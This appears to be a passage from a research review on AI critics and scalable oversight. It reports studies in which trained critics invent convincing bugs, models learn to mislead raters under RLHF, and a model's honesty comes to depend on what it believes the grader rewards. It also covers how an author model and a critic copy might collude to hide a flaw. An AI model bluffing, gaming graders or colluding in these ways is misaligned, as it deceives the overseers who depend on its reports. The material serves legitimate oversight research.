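This is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for test questions, to stop models from guessing when they are unsure. It notes that a language model grader may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

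That weakness matters more for critics, because p is the chance that a rater accepts the criticism, whether or not it is true. The chances in this example are invented:

| Criticism | Chance of acceptance | Worth making if c = 1 | Worth making if c = 3 | Worth making if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug, shown with a failing input | 95% | yes | yes | yes |
| Invented bug, described convincingly | 80% | yes | yes | no |
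| Real bug that is hard to follow | 60% | yes | no | no |

Penalties deter criticisms that raters doubt, which are not always the false ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 suppresses a true criticism but leaves an invented one in place. A penalty of 9 suppresses both, but a more persuasive false criticism that raters accept 95% of the time would still earn a net reward on average.

The same reward can lead a critic to bury a serious flaw under small ones without intending to hide it. With a penalty of 1, a true nitpick that raters accept 90% of the time earns 0.8 on average, while the real bug that is hard to follow earns 0.2. If the critique has room for only two comments, the critic earns the most by listing two nitpicks, unless the reward also depends on how serious each flaw is. Deliberate hiding would also require an incentive to get the answer approved.

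### What trained critics have learned to do

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic by rewarding it for turning a judge against a mathematics solver. They told one version to act as an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that matter, and another to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both versions came to make false and trivial criticisms. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

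Much of the later criticism was still fair, since the critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles won a few votes but rarely a majority, so the normal judge limited how much the critic gained from them. Bluffing became the critic's main tactic only when the team weakened the judge.

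The team also instructed models to mislead. A solver told to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win. A critic told to steer the weakened judge to the wrong verdict kept inventing arithmetic errors, which training did not correct because the judge believed them. In both cases, the reward influenced the final behaviour more than the instructions did.

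The solver's accuracy still improved about as much with the misleading critic as with the ordinary one. A dishonest critic may therefore do little harm to the model it trains against, at least in mathematics. But its critiques would badly mislead a rater who relied on them to judge a particular answer.

A critic can also keep failing to point out errors despite training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that a critic that let false answers pass on one topic improved more slowly when the judge was weaker.

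### Evidence from models that write answers

Other experiments study models that write answers, so they bear on critics only indirectly. The best-known is the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF raised human approval with little or no gain in correctness. They also measured how often raters accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
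|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations. Their wrong programs became harder to read. One passed every test the rater thought of but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before RLHF. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless.

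Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the set-up probably inflated the results. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments about a story without seeing the story. The model in training saw only a short opening section, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to find the right answer. It therefore had little opportunity to learn anything except how to make its answers sound correct.

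The experiment's critics then reran one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and shortened the stories again, accuracy barely improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but may not fully explain why it learned to mislead.

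In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and his co-authors did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human ratings. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute only how strongly ordinary RLHF produces the effect.

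The experiment is therefore weak evidence about typical RLHF. It is more informative about training in which the grader can't tell what is true, as happens whenever raters can't check a critic's claims.

### Right critiques for the wrong reason

A critic that reports real flaws looks the same as one that reports whatever the grader will accept, as long as the grader judges correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these two motives apart, although it did not study critics.

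Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

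| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In related tests of coding style, the model also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little, which suggests it had not simply become more suggestible.

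These were not released models, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Even so, a critic with this disposition would be honest about flaws that raters can confirm and unreliable about the rest. Researchers could apply the same method to a critic by teaching two copies opposite beliefs about which kinds of criticism raters reward, then comparing their critiques of the same answers.

Reading the critic's reasoning would not be enough to tell whether its critiques are honest. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

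### When the author and the critic are the same model

A good argument for building the critic from the same model as the author is that the critic then has the same knowledge. If a model deliberately plants a security hole or knowingly skips a test, a copy of that model has the knowledge to recognise this, which a weaker critic might lack. Debate depends on the same idea, since an opponent of equal ability has the best chance of exposing a lie.

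The argument applies only to flaws the author could detect. If a model wrongly treats comparing the first characters of two paths as safe, its copy probably does too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how far models share mistakes. Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

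similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account.

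They then had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

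Earlier research had found that models favour their own outputs (self-preference). The similarity result extends this to the outputs of other models that make the same mistakes as the judge. Shared mistakes are enough to produce this preference, because a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

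The judges in this study gave verdicts, not critiques, but a critic that accepts an answer too readily will produce few criticisms of it. This may be one reason OpenAI's code reviewer missed more of the known bugs in Codex-written code.

Collusion, in which the critic detects a flaw but leaves it out so that the solver's answer passes, would be worse than a shared mistake. Rewards can discourage this. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver lost whatever the critic gained, and a critic that kept quiet gave up votes. The same model played both roles, yet it conceded less as training went on, which is the opposite of collusion.

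That result doesn't rule out collusion by a model that has aims beyond the reward. Two copies with a shared aim, such as getting a hidden flaw into a product, might accept a lower score for the critic. Cooperation would be easier if the author and the critic both earned points whenever a rater approved the answer, because both could then gain from the critic not mentioning flaws.

### Planted flaws and clean answers

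OpenAI trained CriticGPT using planted flaws. Because the rater knows what the critic should have found, the critic loses reward if it doesn't mention the planted flaw. But a critic could still earn its reward by mentioning that flaw along with invented ones.

Answers known to be correct fill this gap, because any serious objection to them must be wrong. If half the test answers are correct, a critic that objects to everything fails on that half. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses both correct and flawed proofs to test and train models that check mathematical proofs. Experts have marked any errors in each proof. A checker succeeds on a correct proof only if it raises no substantive objection, and on a flawed proof only if its objections match the experts' findings. Objections to steps after the first fatal error don't count as false alarms. This is reasonable, because those steps may depend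 on the error, but it lets a checker add some unfounded objections without penalty.

It is hard to know that an answer is error-free. Experts can certify a proof of moderate length, but a large program that has passed every review may still contain a bug. Penalizing a critic for finding that bug would teach it not to report real bugs. Answers known to be error-free are therefore easiest to obtain for work that people can already check, which is also the work where they least need critics.

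Critics might also recognise the planted or clean examples used to test them, and be careful with those but careless elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models, including GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and acted accordingly.

### Paying for what later proves true

A developer could also delay part of the reward until it is known whether the bug was real, for example from a failing test or an expert investigation. The threshold c/(1 + c) would then apply to the chance that the criticism is true, so the critic would do best by making only the criticisms whose chance of being true it puts above that threshold.

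Checking a random sample of criticisms could help, since investigating all of them would take a lot of work. With a penalty of 3, a criticism is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%. Suppose that a share s of criticisms gets a reliable investigation and that raters decide the rest. An invented bug that raters accept 80% of the time succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − s), so it stops being worthwhile once s is above 6.25%. Encouraging a critic to report a real bug that raters accept only 60% of the time takes much more checking. That bug succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4s, so it becomes worth reporting only when s is above 37.5%.

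Investigating criticisms also doesn't catch flaws that the critic never mentions. Developers could penalise the critic for these omissions only by investigating some of the answers it approved.

The reward must depend on a critique's reasons as well as its verdict. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof checker for matching experts' scores. When a proof was flawed, the checker could earn full reward by predicting the right low score while describing flaws that did not exist, so they added meta-verification, the second check on the stated flaws.

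A critic that can recognize a correct solution and has an incentive to be honest may still not learn to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train two further critics on solutions from a fixed model. One only had to say whether the solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The other was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

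### Critics from other model families

A critic from another developer's model family is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model it critiques. Goel and colleagues found support for using different models in a related setting, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. They attribute this to knowledge that one model has and the other lacks.

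However, models from different developers share many mistakes, and an outside critic may be weaker or have less information about what the author has done. An author that has learned to get past one critic might also get past an unfamiliar one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against one AI judge learned to write answers that also fooled the judges used in common benchmarks.

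A critic that does not train alongside the author may also fall behind. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. One option is to use a critic from the author's own model family for flaws the author can detect and an outside critic for those it can't, but running both costs more and gives raters more criticism to sort through.

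### Training answers to be checkable

Another remedy changes the answers, so that flaws are harder to hide from any checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large GPT-4-family model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had two stages:

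1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

Each round restarts from the original models but adds the latest deceptive solutions to the verifier's examples. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, even when a model as capable as the prover wrote them to be deceptive.

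For comparison, the team also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. With the two-role method, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. The helpful prover also became more accurate, though not as accurate as the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution clearly.

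Later verifiers also generally took longer to fool when the team trained new sneaky provers to attack them. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although that last finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, using a critic as capable as the author has a drawback as well as an advantage, because the author can more easily predict what the critic is likely to miss.

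The training needs problems with known answers, and the experiment used only one fairly easy set. It is still unclear whether solutions would stay checkable on harder tasks without answer keys. The verifier gave only a score, so the experiment did not test written critiques.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could supply subtle planted flaws for training critics. This could produce flaws faster than contractors can, but the deceptive solutions might be recognizable by their style. Under one alternative reward, the later verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. The team attributes this to the helpful and sneaky provers drifting into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find the mistake. A critic trained on such examples could learn the same shortcut.

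## Whether critics keep up as models grow more capable

A critic that reports every flaw it detects can still miss important ones, and stronger models leave subtler flaws. Critiques will stay useful only if critics improve as fast as the models they critique and people can check what the critics write. If a weaker model replaces the human overseer, its comments also have to help the stronger model more than they harm it. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't ensure the others are met, since a critic could find every error in a proof and still not help a rater who can't follow its objections.

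### Critic against author

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 give very different impressions of how good AI critics have become.

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had AI generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies around the world, but they could not have experts review them all. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they wrote a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and measured what share of known errors various AI systems detected. The first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

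The 99% recall applies to papers with one error each. Recall drops when a paper contains several errors, which is common in bad papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, so there is no false-alarm rate for the model that reached 99%. They also found the systems' confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding when a person can skip the review.

The other benchmark is about research designs. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up experiments from prominent machine-learning papers as proposals, then make a second version of each with a single methodological flaw. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed only 2% of the text. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs, and the model under test must pick the sounder design in each. It sees each pair twice, in both orders, and scores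 only if it picks the original both times, so guessing would give 25%.

Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models available, scored 77.9%, compared with 43% for Opus 4.6. It still failed on more than a fifth of the pairs, even though the two versions were presented side by side and had only one important difference between them.

A critic normally sees one piece of work, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each design separately out of 100. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse rating designs separately than comparing them directly.

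Two features of the benchmark make the models look weaker than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved, which left the harder ones. Some of the planted flaws are also not real flaws. Based on a sample reviewed by people with graduate training in the field, the team estimates that 86% of the pairs are valid. But even if Opus 5 failed on every invalid pair, it would still have failed on about 9% of the valid ones.

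### Spotting a flaw and weighing it

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott illustrate what a checker should examine with a paper that claims to use census data and a particular statistical method, and to find an effect of 15 percentage points. Each of these claims can be checked against the data or the code. Many of the flaws in Tampered ML don't involve a false statement. Suppose a proposal compares a new training method with an old one, and the altered version gives the new method more tuning. Every sentence can be accurate and the experiment would run smoothly, but a win for the new method would no longer show that it is better. To catch this flaw, a critic has to work out what the experiment is meant to show and whether it still could.

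Models often noticed the planted flaw but gave it too little weight. When Opus 4.6 picked the original in only one of the two orders, its explanation in that order named the flaw 92% of the time, so these were not lucky guesses. It still preferred the flawed design when the order was reversed. One model called it a red flag that a design left failed runs out of a win rate, but praised the same decision when the order was reversed. Another accepted a leak of information into the experiment because the proposal disclosed it. Models also favoured flawed designs for following common practice or giving more detail.

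Hints helped a great deal. On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when told that one design contained a flaw, and improved further when told the type of flaw. A codebook like CRED may give a checker a similar advantage because it lists the kinds of error to look for, but it would not help with a kind that nobody has listed.

In assisted rating, a flaw that the critic mentions but underrates is less of a problem than one it misses. A rater who reads about the extra tuning can decide how much it matters, as long as the critic doesn't argue it away. A developer who uses only the model's verdict doesn't get that information.

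Neither benchmark shows whether critics are keeping up with authors, because the flaws stay the same as the critics improve, whereas a stronger author would make different mistakes. The few results that vary both the critic and the author are mixed. In 2022, critiques of summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to fault, but OpenAI's later code reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in model-written code than in human-written code.

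### Person against critique

If critiques become too hard for people to judge, people could get help with judging them. Recursive reward modelling, the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues, builds up this help in rounds. For research proposals, it might go like this:

1. Developers train assistants on narrow questions that people can judge reliably, such as whether an experiment tests a model on data it has already seen.
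2. People use these assistants to rate whole proposals, which they could not rate well alone.
3. A reward model learns to predict the assisted ratings, and a new model trains against it until it evaluates whole proposals well.
4. The new model becomes an assistant for something harder, such as comparing research programmes, and the process starts again.

An alternative leaves out the training between rounds and adds more levels of critique. One model answers, another criticises the answer, a third criticises the critique, and a person judges the last critique. In their 2025 experiments with exam questions, Wen and colleagues found that people judged critiques of other people's answers more accurately than the answers themselves. When people judged critiques of those critiques, accuracy rose again, from 90.6% to 93.8% in school mathematics and from 60.9% to 67.2% in English reading. In both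 subjects, this was more accurate than a majority vote that took the same total effort.

The results were less encouraging when models wrote the answers and critiques. The questions in this case were harder, and the models answered them better than the participants did.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
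| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four tests. The drops were only one to three questions out of 64, so they don't show that an extra level does harm, but accuracy didn't improve steadily as it did when people wrote everything. By the last column, people were also adding little of their own. Their accuracy was between 0.8 points below and 3.9 points above that of the model's last critiques, which they had just read.

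Wen and colleagues also ran the chain with models alone, and those results suggest why it stalls. On questions that the models often got wrong, the outcome depended heavily on the two texts the critic received. When both answers were correct, Qwen2.5-14B nearly always reached the correct answer. When only one was correct, it was right 55.5% of the time, not much better than chance. When both were wrong, it reached the correct answer 1.1% of the time. Gemma2-9B at first recovered from two wrong answers 13.6% of the time, but that rate fell to 4.8% at the next level and 2.7% at the one after.

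So each level of critique mostly agreed with the level below. If both answers contain the same mistake, both critiques will probably accept it, and so will the critiques of those critiques. The human evaluator then has six texts that are consistent with one another. The models tested were small ones from 2024, and current models would surely do better when one answer is right and the other wrong. A mistake shared by both answers is harder to catch, because no critique is likely to dispute it. Adding another level helps only if the critic at that level can notice a mistake that all the earlier ones missed.

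### Weak overseer against strong model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight fares when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between the two and borrow the Elo ratings used in chess, which turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_system − R_overseer)/400))

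An overseer rated 400 points below the evader would win about 9% of the time. A model's rating in an oversight game can differ from its general rating. In this framework, a very weak model can't play, a very strong one has nothing left to gain, and in between, the game rating rises linearly with general capability. The slope can differ between overseer and evader. If extra capability helps the evader more than the overseer, oversight gets harder as both improve.

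They fitted these lines for four games: debate, finding a backdoor hidden in code, the party game Mafia and a wargame. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer, they calculated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
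| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Adding smaller steps to the chain doesn't always help, since each step is easier but also gives oversight another opportunity to fail. A simplified version of the calculation shows the effect. It divides a gap of 400 points into equal steps and requires the overseer to win every one:

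| Steps | Success if equals have even chances | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% |

When the capability gap between an overseer and the model it checks is split into steps, an overseer with no natural advantage does worse with every added step. An overseer with a large advantage does better with two steps than with one, but further steps make it do worse. Recursive reward modelling is also a chain of such steps, so it would need tasks on which the checker has a considerable advantage over an equally capable author.

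In the games, the system tries to defeat its overseer. A weak critic has an easier job when the stronger model uses the critic's comments to improve an answer. In June 2026, Jin and colleagues tested this on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. Alone, the weak model (Qwen3-1.7B) solved 40% of the problems and the strong one (Qwen3-8B) solved 71.7%. When the strong model revised its answers after reading the weak model's comments, it solved 75%, two more of the 60 problems than it solved alone.

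The gains were larger when the strong model had many attempts. On a set of hard science questions, at least one of 16 answers was correct for 83.8% of questions without comments and 90.4% with them, but someone would still have to recognise which answer was correct. When the researchers took one comment at random and reused it for all 16 answers to the same question, the figure was 87.4%. About half of the gain remained, so the comments didn't need to fit each answer very closely. The researchers did not test revision without a comment, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

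Comments could also do harm. When the team deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 83.3%, slightly below the result with no comments. They therefore filter the comments before training on them. A comment stays in the training data only if it passes two checks:

- Outcome: after reading the comment, the strong model reaches a correct answer.
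- Relevance: the comment is relevant to the original answer and useful as guidance for revising it.

Without the outcome check, the training data could include advice that sounded sensible but didn't help. The strong model then trains to answer as it would have if it had seen the comment, so that it no longer needs the critic. After each round, the weak model comments on the new answers. Jin and colleagues report that the strong model keeps improving over successive rounds.

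The outcome check requires known answers. The weak critic doesn't need to know the answer itself, because its bad advice can be detected with an answer key. When a task is beyond the overseer's ability and has no answer key, only the relevance check remains, and a misleading comment can look relevant.

### Where a test or proof checker decides

For some work, people can find out whether the result is correct without a critique. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many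 years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. These difficulties don't cast doubt on the proof, because Lean's check doesn't depend on a reader's understanding. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and they may want AI help to learn why the proof works.

A reliable score can do the same for research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem from alignment research: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct labels. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and that the Claude agents had closed 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.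 The agents could try any idea without someone first judging whether it sounded promising, because the score showed whether it had worked.

Much of safety research has no such score. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and uses benchmarks and automated tests for common failures such as deception and flattery. These can show that a fix reduces the failures they cover, but not that a model will behave well in situations no tester has thought of, or once it is capable enough to get away with more bad behavior. The value of a research direction depends on results that don't exist yet. Ebadian and colleagues note that the only way to settle even some choices within one experiment may be to run both versions. Testing whether a very capable system is safe could mean deploying it.

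People are therefore likely to depend on critiques most for judgements like those in Tampered ML, where the critics' accuracy is hard to measure.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated this problem for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known proponents of the view that superhuman AI, built with anything like current methods, would probably cause human extinction. Irving was the lead author of the 2018 debate proposal and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that today's human institutions, and any that closely resemble them, probably can't align superintelligence. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

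*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that AI has often spent little time at the level of the best humans before going far beyond it. Within a year, Go AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general ability follows the same course, people may have very little time to test evaluation methods before they can no longer check the results.

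In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky objected to oversight more directly. He argued that a system much smarter than its overseers considers options they would never think of, so they can't tell from its output what the consequences will be. Setting models against each other stops working if they cooperate, and sufficiently capable models could work out that they do better by cooperating. Developers also couldn't learn from failure in the usual way, because the first serious failure of a system that powerful might leave no chance to try again. On this view, a good record with weaker systems is poor evidence that oversight will work on stronger ones, since it comes from conditions in which oversight could fail safely.

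In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that now is the right time to slow AI development. All the evidence so far comes from systems below the superhuman level, and Irving expects an abrupt change as systems pass it. Nobody can yet prove that a scalable oversight method would keep working, even in a simplified mathematical setting. Current models become less accurate after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them don't show how superhuman debaters would behave. Obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flaw, still have no good solution.

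Irving nevertheless thinks that the leading companies' mix of character training, models that help supervise other models, and close monitoring could work, and that researchers can study superhuman oversight before superhuman systems exist. They can describe such a system mathematically and look for proofs that a given protocol succeeds or fails. They can also design small experiments to expose an obstacle early. The best example is obfuscated arguments, which first appeared in debates between people, long before any model could have produced them. Researchers could then formalize the problem and test new protocols against it. Irving hopes developers can use this kind of work to learn which of the many possible training methods to avoid.

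The disagreement seems to be about whether theory and small experiments can reveal the important failures in advance. Finding one obstacle early is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how many others would appear only in a superhuman system. Yudkowsky's claim is also about institutions, because even if a sound protocol exists, developers would have to find it in time, recognise it as sound and use it under competitive pressure. Irving's wish to slow down suggests a similar worry about time.

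Paul Christiano, who worked with Irving on the original debate proposal, is also doubtful about existing methods. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. People would then have to judge whether that solution is sound without a known answer to check it against.
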